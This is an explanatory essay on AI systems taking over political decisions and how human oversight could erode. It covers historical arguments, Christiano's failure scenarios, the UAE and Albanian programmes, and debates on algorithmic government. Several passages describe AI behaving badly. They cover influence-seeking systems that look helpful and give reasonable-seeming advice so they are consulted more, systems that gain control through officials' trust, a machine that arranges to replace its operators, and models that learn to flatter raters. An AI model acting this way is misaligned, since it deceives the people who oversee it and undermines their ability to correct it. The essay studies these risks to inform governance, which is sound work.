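# Self-improving AI in political decision-making and the loss of human oversight

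## The scenario and where the idea comes from

In this scenario, states come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) for political and strategic decisions while the AI systems improve themselves or evolve with little human direction. People who worry about this future expect human oversight to shrink. Human oversight means people's ability to understand, correct and stop an AI system, and their authority and time to do so.

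No government has reached this state. Some parts of the scenario exist and others are forecasts. Nobody has observed them together, so the claim about oversight rests on argument.

### Models, versions and agents

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, images or figures and computes an output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a language model, engineers start with random weights and have the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward answers that human raters prefer, or answers that a program can check, such as working code. The developers know how they trained the model, but they usually cannot tell from the weights why it gave a particular answer.

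A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Models improve mostly when the developer trains a new one, or trains the old one further, and releases the result as a new version. Customers who use a model over the internet may have little say in when the supplier retires the old version. The new version can be better on average and still get some questions wrong that the old one handled well, so a test of one version is only partial evidence about the next.

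An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools. If an official asks which hospitals are overspending, a simple chatbot returns an answer, while an agent might also open the hospitals' accounts, compare their spending, write to them and file a report.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its makers and users intend. It is hard to achieve partly because training rewards what developers can measure, which rarely matches exactly what they intend. For example, a model rewarded for high human ratings may learn to flatter the raters.

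### Three conditions and a claimed result

The scenario requires AI to take part in political decisions, AI to improve itself, and AI systems to evolve without anyone directing the overall process. Popular accounts often present these conditions together, but each can hold without the others.

A government could use the same unchanging AI model to rank its flood-defence projects for ten years. This would be delegation, which means handing over part of a decision, anywhere from gathering facts to acting without review. It would not involve self-improvement or evolution.

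AI self-improvement can happen without government involvement. In its recursive form, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the AI company Anthropic's own figure that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. This shows AI doing a good deal of the work, but it doesn't show that each generation speeds up the next.

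Evolution requires only variation, inheritance and selection. If thousands of hobbyists copy a freely available model, alter it, and pass on the variants that people like, some variants spread and others vanish, even though no AI system designed any of them and no ministry uses them.

Oversight can also shrink for ordinary reasons, as when a ministry dismisses the staff who check its contractors, and it could survive all three conditions if the checks grew along with the systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They describe the route to permanent loss of control in four steps: consequential authority passes to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the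 loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence, and extensive delegation by a government is evidence for the first step at most.

### Wiener: machines too fast to correct

The fear that machines will rule people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 predicted that machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world". Butler did not explain how people might lose control of something they had built and could, in theory, switch off.

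Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people's understanding of a machine has to keep pace with its performance. They might in principle come to understand everything it does, but if it finishes its task before they have worked out what it is doing, their criticism comes too late to matter.

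Wiener's evidence came from board games. Checkers (draughts) programs scored each possible move by weighing factors such as pieces gained and mobility. The learning versions also stopped periodically to review past games and calculate which weighting would have fitted the wins better than the losses. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it, though it remained clumsy in the end game. This is a narrow kind of self-improvement, since the program adjusted how it weighed factors that people had given it.

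Wiener then moved from checkers to nuclear war. He argued that nobody could train a machine for it on real experience, because enough experience would probably mean that humanity was already gone. The programmers would have to use a war game, and if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed national survival. Even with a working switch, the operator could fail to stop the machine because he didn't know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with healthy muscles who cannot stand up because he can no longer sense his body's position.

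Wiener's argument about speed applies best where action is fast and irrevocable, as in a missile exchange. In politics, a parliament may debate a budget for months, which gives people plenty of time to react to any one decision. But the argument can also apply to how often the system itself changes. If auditors need a year to understand a model and its supplier replaces it every six months, each version will be replaced before they understand it. This extends Wiener's argument beyond the cases he discussed, though he observed that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

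Sienicki and Sienicki express a similar idea as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and C_control(t) is the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. If capabilities grow faster than control, the gap G widens. The formula is shorthand, as they admit, because neither quantity has an agreed unit. A widening gap may still leave a safe margin, and a constant one may already be dangerous.

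### Good: machines that design machines, and advise

The statistician I. J. Good contributed the idea of self-improvement without an obvious stopping point. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected that once the first ultraintelligent machine existed, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He called the first one the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*.

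Good had already connected the idea to government three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. Such machines, "properly 'motivated'", could make useful political and economic suggestions. He thought these would be needed because the machines' success would create political problems, with the end of disease causing overpopulation and cheap robots causing unemployment. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he suggested, the two machines could meet at a summit and decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which he called "a possible route to world government".

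The tone is half joking, and he guessed the date as 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not. The argument depends on there being no ceiling. A machine that surpasses its designers can improve on their work once, but each later step may be harder than the one before. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, list diminishing returns among the frictions that could slow it.

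A footnote in the 1962 essay may be the part most relevant to government. In it, Good suggested that people would tend to credit a machine with a judgement when it made a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. In that sense of the word, a ministry that values a system more for its judgement is less able to explain the advice it takes.

In 1966, a writer named Cade stated the political dilemma explicitly in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes at length. Cade argued that a nation that paid for a superhuman machine would want to use it for major decisions of national policy. If the government restricted the data it gave the machine, the advice would get worse, but if it restricted nothing, it would in effect hand control of the country to the machine. Governments could not abstain either, because a nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the rest.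 Cade expected the major powers to have to choose between handing control to "mechanical ministers" and submitting to countries that had already done so. The argument is weakest where it treats the choice about data as all-or-nothing. Governments routinely take advice from experts who have only some of the relevant information, and a partly informed machine might still be worth consulting.

Good returned to the subject in 1970 to answer people who proposed simply cutting the power. In another passage from Muehlhauser's timeline, he wrote that the machine could recommend who should operate it and how well to pay them, and later have robots replace them. In this scenario, the machine would gain influence over its operators through ordinary staffing advice that somebody accepts.

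### Christiano: authority in name only

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two AI failures that could feed into each other. Both were slower than the catastrophe people usually pictured by the 2010s, in which a single malicious system surprised its makers and quickly overpowered everyone else. Christiano thought that picture was probably wrong.

In one scenario, the problem starts with measurement. Large-scale trial and error works well for goals that are easy to score over short periods, and badly for other goals. For example, it is easier to persuade a voter than to help him work out whom he should support, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI makes measurable goals much easier to achieve, institutions drift towards them, and legislation may end up optimised to look as though it addresses real problems. For a while, people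 would notice and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and there might be no moment at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The other failure concerns systems whose behaviour tends to expand their own influence. Training selects whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would have good reason to perform well, so it would look helpful early on. Christiano's examples include systems that make apparently reasonable policy recommendations so that people will consult them more widely. He said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he saw a reason for hope. Because developers modify successful systems gradually, they might get roughly well-behaved ones before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to be a useful strategy. The whole account is a conditional forecast, and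 his examples of automated government are imagined.

Its most useful contribution here is an ending in which bureaucracies, police forces and armies automate until human control depends on machinery that nobody fully understands, and leaders one day find that their authority is nominal. A general issues an order and nothing happens. In the terms that later sections use, the leaders keep formal authority (the legal right to decide) but have lost real authority (effective control over what is decided).

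*AI 2027*, a longer narrative that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines this concern with Good's. In the story, an American company uses each generation of its AI to build the next, and the newest systems become advisers to the US government. The story has two endings. In one, the systems pursue their own aims, and officials' trust in their advice helps them gain control. In the other, the developers slow down and build systems whose reasoning people can follow, and a small committee of officials and executives stays in charge. Most of the technical change happens within about a year. The political part of the plot could prove right even if that timetable is badly wrong, because officials could come to depend on AI advice even if the technology advanced much more slowly.

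### How this differs from a sudden takeover

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys what experts expect, including those who fear that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI. Their predictions range from a single system that cooperates at first and then seizes power to people gradually ceding control as AI replaces them in economic, political and social roles. The scenario here is nearer to the second prediction and close to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

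Humans can lose oversight gradually, without the attack that defenders would have to foresee and survive in a sudden takeover. Officials authorise each step, often for good reasons, and the courts and elections may carry on as before. This can happen without hostile intent, and without any AI system breaking a law or escaping from a laboratory.

The boundary is not sharp, though. Christiano conceded that the faster AI progresses, the closer his expectations come to the caricature he was rejecting. The slow failure he described can also end abruptly if a war or cyberattack hits a society that can no longer run its institutions without AI. Many experts expect neither ending. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents think AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the existing economic and political order. They can accept that ministries will delegate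 a great deal to AI and still reject the conclusion that humans will lose control.

### An invented case: the budget system

The following case is invented. A finance ministry buys an AI system from a private supplier to help with the annual budget. The ministry gives the system a mandate, meaning permission to do certain tasks within certain limits. In the first year, the mandate covers only summarising the spending requests that other departments send in. Officials also read the original requests and find few mistakes in the summaries.

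In the second year, the ministry adds revenue forecasts and a list of possible savings. In the third, the system drafts the three budget options that the minister sees, and the officials who used to draft them move to other work. In the fourth, it becomes an agent with access to the payment software and may shift money between programmes, up to a ceiling, without prior approval, while the minister still signs every budget.

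The supplier sends a new model version about every six months. Its engineers increasingly rely on the current version to build the next one. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less of this work could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. When the ministry asks why the latest version is less favourable to rural bus subsidies, the supplier may not have a good answer.

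Other ministries copy the settings and instructions of whichever system seems to do best, adjust them, and pass them on. In practice, they judge a system by whether its budget got through parliament with little trouble, because they can see that within months, while the soundness of a pension forecast may take decades to show. The ability to get budgets passed smoothly therefore spreads, even though nobody chose it as the goal for the whole group of systems.

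## How much of a political decision an AI system can take over

In the hypothetical finance ministry, the minister signs the budget in both the first year and the fourth, so her signature doesn't show how much of the decision the AI system has taken over. We can see the change only by splitting the decision into stages and asking who does the work at each one.

### Stages and degrees

A decision about a rural bus subsidy can be divided into seven stages. Someone puts the subsidy on this year's list of things to decide (setting the agenda). Someone finds out how many people ride the buses and what the routes cost (gathering facts), and writes up two or three things the ministry could do (drafting options). Someone judges how much a pensioner's trip to the clinic matters compared with a repaired bridge (weighing values). The minister picks an option (choosing), officials pay the bus companies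 or stop paying them (carrying out), and a year or two later auditors examine the results (reviewing). In real decisions the stages overlap, but the division is useful because an AI system can do nearly all of one stage and none of another.

Weighing values is rarely a separate step in a political decision. For example, a transport forecast that counts only fares and fuel gives no weight to whether people can get to a clinic. An AI system that officially only gathers facts can therefore make some of the value judgments, even though nobody delegated them to it.

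Delegation at any stage also comes in degrees. The table sorts them by what a person has to do to get a different result.

| Degree | What the system does about the buses | What a person must do to get a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports passenger numbers and costs | Choose freely, since there is no proposal to reject |
| Recommends | Advises cutting the subsidy by a fifth | Reject the advice and pick something else |
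| Drafts | Writes the budget text containing the cut | Rewrite the text or order another |
| Decides unless someone objects | Schedules the cut to take effect in 14 days | Notice in time and object |
| Decides without review | Makes the cut | Discover it afterwards and reverse it, if possible |

An AI system's control increases most when it goes from drafting decisions to making ones that take effect unless someone objects. Nothing happens if an official ignores a draft, but a scheduled cut to bus service goes ahead unless she stops it. Otherwise, the levels are only roughly ordered by how much control the system has. For example, an official who asks for three drafts with opposite aims may have more freedom to decide than one who gets a single confident recommendation.

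The degree of automation is also a poor guide to the stakes. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) notes that Los Angeles and New York use AI to adjust traffic signals continuously. These systems do not wait for a person to approve each change, but a badly timed light delays drivers by only a minute. A system that only makes recommendations can do far more harm, as with the military targeting systems covered in a later section.

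### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, gives the standard account of how someone can keep the right to decide but lose control of the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, and at first neither knows which is which. The boss finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder.

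A boss who finds out what each project would bring picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves whatever he proposes, because his interests partly overlap with hers and a blind guess could be disastrous. If neither finds out, they do nothing. If the boss finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, his proposal decides the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e. This probability is his real authority, while the boss holds formal authority throughout.

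Suppose the minister is the boss and the budget system is the subordinate, with invented numbers. The ministry's analysts understand half of the choices well enough to judge them independently (E = 0.5), and the system nearly always has a proposal it can support (e = 0.95). The system's proposal then settles about 48% of cases. When the analysts move to other work, E falls to 0.1 and the share rises to about 86%, although nobody has changed the law, the mandate or the software.

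Whether this hurts the minister depends on α, the probability that the subordinate's favourite project is also the boss's. If her favourite outcome counts as 1 and any other as 0, then at α = 0.9 losing the analysts lowers her expected result from 0.93 to 0.87, which she might accept to save their salaries. At α = 0.5 it falls from 0.74 to 0.53. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed and known, but the minister has to guess it, and it may change every six months when the supplier sends a new version of the system.

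In the model, a boss may also gain by leaving a subordinate alone, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to find things out. This argument has no obvious counterpart for software, which doesn't get discouraged. The other reason for leaving a subordinate alone, that the boss is short of time, applies fully to ministers.

The analogy understates the minister's problem, because an informed boss in the model can pick any project, while she sees only three budget options. She may understand all three perfectly and never learn that the ministry could have kept the buses by delaying a motorway. Whether she can get a fourth option, and how quickly, is a better test than the usual one, which would count her as well informed. If the people who could write that option have left, it may take several weeks, too late for a budget due on Friday. She may also expect much more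 blame for a bad result if she overrides the system than if she follows it.

Santoro calls a similar problem the "oversight fallacy", in which officials keep reviewing outputs after the real discretion has moved into the design of the system. One of his examples is a machine-learning system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that combines administrative records into risk scores used to help screen child-welfare cases. In his account, choices about data, objectives and trade-offs are made before any reviewer sees a result.

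His most detailed example, a platform that runs a whole city's traffic, energy, policing and budget, is hypothetical, and he concedes that public administration has not fully adopted such integrated systems. When discretion moves to an earlier stage, it often passes to other people. If a contractor's engineer chose the weights, the minister has lost authority to the engineer. Authority passes to the AI system only where nobody chose the weights, for instance because training produced a preference that no one asked for. The two cases call for different remedies, since a minister can at least summon the engineer.

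### The programme in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made one of the boldest public commitments to AI in civilian government. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report of the cabinet meeting by the state news agency WAM, gave the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed wrote on social media that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

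Taken literally, that sentence means AI would handle most stages of a decision at the highest degree of delegation, and would also improve itself. The self-improvement probably refers to adjusting a service, since in the longer statement that WAM published, the sheikh spoke of AI evaluating results and introducing improvements. He did not describe AI systems that build better AI systems.

The steps that followed were more modest. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, along with training for 80,000 federal employees. It also ordered each ministry to form a team for the project, headed by the minister, as Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations* reported. Two days after that meeting the government launched its first agents, and The National described what each would do:

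- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services.
- The tax-auditing agent helps to verify and review data.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the human staff who answer the public.
- The technical-support agent manages IT services and assists the technicians.

By this description, only the technical-support agent does much on its own. The others mostly provide information and perhaps make recommendations or write drafts, but none of the systems chooses a policy.

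In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop on using AI agents for policy formulation, foresight and decision-making. Its core principle was "human leads, AI enables", ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). A minister who approves 300 AI recommendations a week without reading them is still formally leading. The principle therefore fits every degree in the table except perhaps the last, and does little to limit how much of a decision AI can take over.

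In September, Sheikh Mohammed unveiled the Cabinet AI Advisor, the part of the programme closest to high politics. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes its 32 specialised assistants, which analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects, compare practice abroad and connect new topics to past cabinet decisions. The system takes national priorities into account when it evaluates proposals, and it gives ministers a final recommendation on each subject. It then monitors the decisions and how officials carry them out.

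The ministers still choose, but the system gathers the facts, helps weigh values and takes part in the review, so it resembles the budget system more closely than anything else in the programme does. If one system both advises and monitors, something it left out of its assessment of a law may also be missing when it checks how the law worked. Separate assistants could reduce that risk if they used different data or models. To judge how much real authority the system has, outsiders would need to know how often ministers reject its recommendations and how often they ask for an option it didn't offer.

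By that point the government had finished the project's first phase, in which it mainly prepared by training staff, assessing services and choosing priorities. Some of the projects ministries had proposed were to be implemented in the next phase, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*, a Bulgarian report based on WAM's coverage.

On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy. The 50% target now covered operations, services and procedures, and the wording had softened to "models supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The cabinet also wants to halve the time government takes to complete operations and develop strategies, and to improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline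 and a definition of quality.

At the same meeting the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build, run and exchange AI agents through a single secure gateway. This exchange resembles the copying between ministries in the budget case, but here the government set up the channel deliberately and could inspect what passes through it. A personal assistant called Mira will open to the public in March 2027, starting with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

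That article calls the technology "assistive AI". Two days later, when 17 companies and other partners joined FedAI, the same newspaper wrote in *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) that the platform lets AI manage government processes "with little human intervention". The wording may differ only because of translation from Arabic, but the first phrase describes AI that informs an official and the second describes AI that replaces her. The announcements don't make clear which kind the government will count towards its 50%.

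The share of government work that AI can take over depends heavily on what is counted. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said the government could reach 50% if the figure meant AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He thought that problems of trust and accountability still held back full autonomy in complex areas. Renewing a passport follows fixed criteria and leaves an official little to decide, so automating a million renewals transfers less political authority than automating the drafting of one tax law. Automating simple services can also do serious harm, as the benefit scandals in a later section show, but that harm comes mainly from errors in applying a policy that people chose.

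Nothing in the UAE's announcements forbids an official from overruling a single AI recommendation. Declining to hand a service to AI at all would be harder for a minister, because the government assesses ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new system, as WAM reported in April. The government also plans to introduce the agents in phases and assess their performance as it goes, so a bad result could in principle stop a rollout. The prime minister could also cancel the whole programme. So far, people at the top are using their authority to push the officials below them to delegate to AI. The announcements show how strong that push is, but they are poor evidence of how much real authority has moved to AI.

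### Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister. Diella was to take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100% corruption-free", according to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*. The system would then have chosen who won contracts worth large sums, and The Express Tribune noted at the time that the government gave no details about human oversight.

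A year later Diella was not awarding tenders. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that her colleagues had only just finished writing the technical specifications. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), which quotes her in Spanish, also reports that Diella has no staff or budget of its own and that the government never named anyone who would be legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

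Diella works as an assistant, carrying out administrative tasks at the level of a clerk. People describe what they need in ordinary language, and Diella opens the right service and helps prepare the document. In a video message in November 2026, the avatar said that its newest version handles about 20,000 exchanges a day with citizens and that more than 160,000 documents had been issued with its help since 2025. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* quotes these figures, which are the government's own.

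The message was part of the launch of a new procurement system, in which the government plans to use AI to analyse risk and prepare documents. *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, so bidders would no longer have to collect their papers for every tender. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for other procurement tasks. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that the process would "not be closed off on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand. These plans fall well short of having AI take every decision.

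Losing bidders could use manual checking to challenge a result, and they have a strong motive to do so. But this doesn't settle the question before the court, because a bidder who finds a mistake still needs a person with the power to change the award.

Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. The investigation is still open. The contract to develop Diella was not among the tenders in question, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), and ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. The case still weakens the original argument for an AI minister. Rama had said that Diella has no personal interests, which is true of software, but the people who write its specifications and hold its passwords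 may have such interests.

Diella has a minister's title, whose legal meaning is disputed, but hardly any real authority, which makes it almost the reverse of the budget system. Measuring delegation by job titles would rank Albania far ahead of the UAE, although the UAE has delegated more.

### Drafting regulations

The clearest civilian example in the United States comes from the Department of Transportation. The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft federal regulations. This would give a language model a large share of one stage of lawmaking, though a plan is weaker evidence than a count of finished rules.

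In the United States, a draft rule can be changed or rejected at several stages. An agency normally has to publish the proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down a final rule that the agency has not justified. In principle, a bad draft therefore faces more scrutiny than most ministerial decisions.

In practice, how much of a decision an AI system takes over depends a lot on whether the agency still has people who know the subject. A regulation comes with a long explanation of why the agency chose it over the alternatives. Engineers who write that explanation sometimes discover halfway through that they can't defend the rule. If a model writes both the rule and its defence, the reviewer receives a finished argument and has to know the subject well to see what is missing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agency keeps its formal authority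 under this procedure, but its real authority depends on E, the chance that its own people know enough to judge the draft.

There is still a good case for the practice, because much regulatory text is routine. If the agency keeps its specialists, spending less time on boilerplate may give them more time for the hard parts, which would raise E.

### The prime minister's chatbot

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used AI chatbots for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that nobody had voted for a chatbot. His defenders could reply that prime ministers have always taken informal advice from friends, newspapers and taxi drivers.

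By the table, this is the mildest kind of delegation, because the chatbot informs or at most recommends, and the prime minister can freely ignore it. Yet it is harder to assess than the UAE's cabinet system. The chatbot has no mandate, because no public body decided what it was for. The prime minister may consult it at any stage of a decision, including the weighing of values, which a leader has the least excuse for delegating. Even he may not know what difference an answer made. If he reads a fluent case against his plan and drops the plan the next day, he may sincerely believe that he changed his mind on his own.

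A human adviser might have just as much influence as an AI system, but colleagues know who the adviser is and can guess at his loyalties, and a parliamentary committee may be able to question him. Several governments could also be using the same popular chatbot for advice, so any slant in its answers would reach all of them. But a leader surrounded by people who agree with him may have more real choice if he uses an AI system that he can instruct to argue against him.

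A log of the questions and answers would let an auditor see which arguments reached the prime minister and whether he had asked for opposing ones. But a leader who expects his questions to be published will ask safer ones, or ask them on a private phone.

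## The case for giving AI political authority, and the case against

Some people argue that in certain areas an AI system should make the decisions because it would make them better than the people who do so now. This goes further than what Kristersson's defenders had to show, which was only that a prime minister may ask a chatbot for advice.

Supporters of giving AI political authority argue partly that governments waste evidence. An understaffed revenue agency can't connect all the financial records it holds, while software can search them continuously for signs of tax evasion. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), a standard philosophical objection to government by algorithm, concedes this point and also concedes that algorithms already predict better than human experts in certain fields.

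Asia Times reports that supporters also expect AI to make faster and more consistent decisions with less political bias. Two families with the same income and number of children should get the same benefit, whichever official handles their case. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that privileged majorities may prefer human officials because they can count on those officials to be biased in their favour, but he doesn't endorse it, since programmers can build their own biases into a system. Consistency also makes mistakes more widespread, because a system that misapplies a rule does so in every case rather than only in one caseworker's files.

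The remaining arguments for giving AI political authority are that it would be less corrupt and less short-sighted than politicians. Software has no relatives to favor with government contracts, and it doesn't face elections, so it could give full weight to a pension shortfall in 2060. But its time horizon depends on how its makers train it and how its buyers judge it. The ministries in the invented budget case judged their systems by whether this year's budget passed smoothly, a standard about as short-sighted as a politician's.

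### From better decisions to the right to decide

The Norwegian researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra set out the argument premise by premise. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, deliberately took an extreme case, in which AI systems that nobody fully understands make policy with a high degree of automation. His argument has three premises:

1. People should judge policies by the fundamental moral values of their society, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
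2. Society should implement the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions.

He provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to discover and enact policies, though people would still choose society's goals. He does not think AI can fill this role yet, and says readers may treat the paper as "null and void" unless that changes.

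To set aside technical doubts, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests, it far outperforms human experts, but nobody can work out how. Sætra asks whether people should use it.

The thought experiment takes for granted the tests that would be hardest to run. A chess program can be judged by whether it wins, but when a country adopts one tax reform, nobody can observe what the rejected one would have done. Sætra's main example is the AI Economist, a system that designed taxes that raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulated economy. He acknowledges that such examples are limited and hypothetical.

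The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. If an AI system finds the best policy, a minister can satisfy the second premise by enacting it herself. Giving the system the final say helps only where she would act too slowly or wrongly reject its advice. The argument therefore requires evidence that her vetoes do more harm than good, and the simulation doesn't provide any.

Sætra then considers five political objections. The first two are that people need politics to live well, as Aristotle thought, and that they won't regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it. He replies that few citizens make policy today, and that if AI handled the details, politics would concern only basic values, which more people could understand and debate. Citizens could also help design the AI systems, he adds, citing WeBuildAI, a project in which participants shaped the algorithm for a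 food-donation service, making it more efficient and, in their view, fairer.

That example may not apply widely, because people who run a food charity largely agree on its purpose, while taxpayers often disagree about what a tax is for. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, a research review, warns that participation under expert rule tends to be shallow and one-way, with experts treating public demands as a sign that they haven't explained the policy well enough.

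The third objection is that machines lack morality and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra answers that this would rule out even brake assistance in cars. He is right about the objection as he words it, but a critic could narrow it to decisions that impose a loss on some people to benefit others, which brake assistance doesn't make.

The last two objections concern transparency and accountability. Sætra replies that politicians already rely on experts they can't follow, and that people could judge AI by its results. The AI's makers could be legally liable for its decisions, or a human council could supervise it. He concedes that few people can exercise that kind of control, so the council would need to be educated and organised in advance.

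Sætra's defence therefore depends on people keeping democratic control of society's values and having backup arrangements that let them intervene or scale back the AI. He mentions that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour. He also warns that putting AI in power puts its makers in power, most of whom want to maximise profit. He mostly leaves aside bias, privacy and liberty. In *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, he said that every government mixes technocracy and democracy, but that we should be wary of "trying to go all out".

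### Good decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's objection to "algocracy" would apply even if every decision were good. He uses the term for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions, not for machines seizing power.

Legitimacy is what gives a government the right to coerce people. Some philosophers think it comes from good results, and others think it comes from fair procedures. Danaher thinks both matter, because accurate verdicts wouldn't excuse cruelty to witnesses, nor would respectful hearings excuse a predictably terrible outcome. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and this reliance makes both harder.

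Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's "chaotic storage" system, which puts each item wherever a shelf has room. Workers know the purpose is efficiency but can't find anything without the software. He fears citizens could end up in the same position with the state. Knowing the general purpose may be enough in a warehouse, but he thinks people subject to a tax authority must be able to examine and dispute the factors behind its decisions, because the state owes them respect as moral equals.

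Having a person review the output would not fully solve this. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, people often can't tell why a machine-learning system produced a given result, and developers build each new program on older ones. Even when specialists can understand a system, ordinary citizens must rely on them. Danaher calls this the threat of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more.

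Sætra answers that AI needs only to improve on existing governments, which are already hard to understand. Danaher regards today's deference to experts as a compromise that people should reduce if they can, and he expects algorithms to make it worse. The comparison with experts also overlooks that a parliamentary committee can question an economist, then call another who disagrees, and learn from the disagreement. Language models, which became widely available only after Danaher wrote, can answer follow-up questions too. That weakens his claim that algorithms reduce understanding, provided that the model's explanation matches what actually produced its answer.

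### AI as a tool for overseers

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could make American government easier to check. Since the railway age, Congress has created expert agencies to deal with complicated technology, and their expertise has made them hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. Judges who couldn't assess the science checked the procedure instead, and the procedures piled up. It took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number in the government's air-quality standard for fine particles.

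Caputo wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand an action and tell who is responsible for it. A judge or a congressional committee could use AI to query a huge record, translate its technical parts and find the assumptions the conclusion depends on. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions. An update that in effect amended a rule would require new procedure, and courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems. He thinks existing technology could support this after careful testing. He is less sure that anyone will be able to verify that a system pursued only authorised aims.

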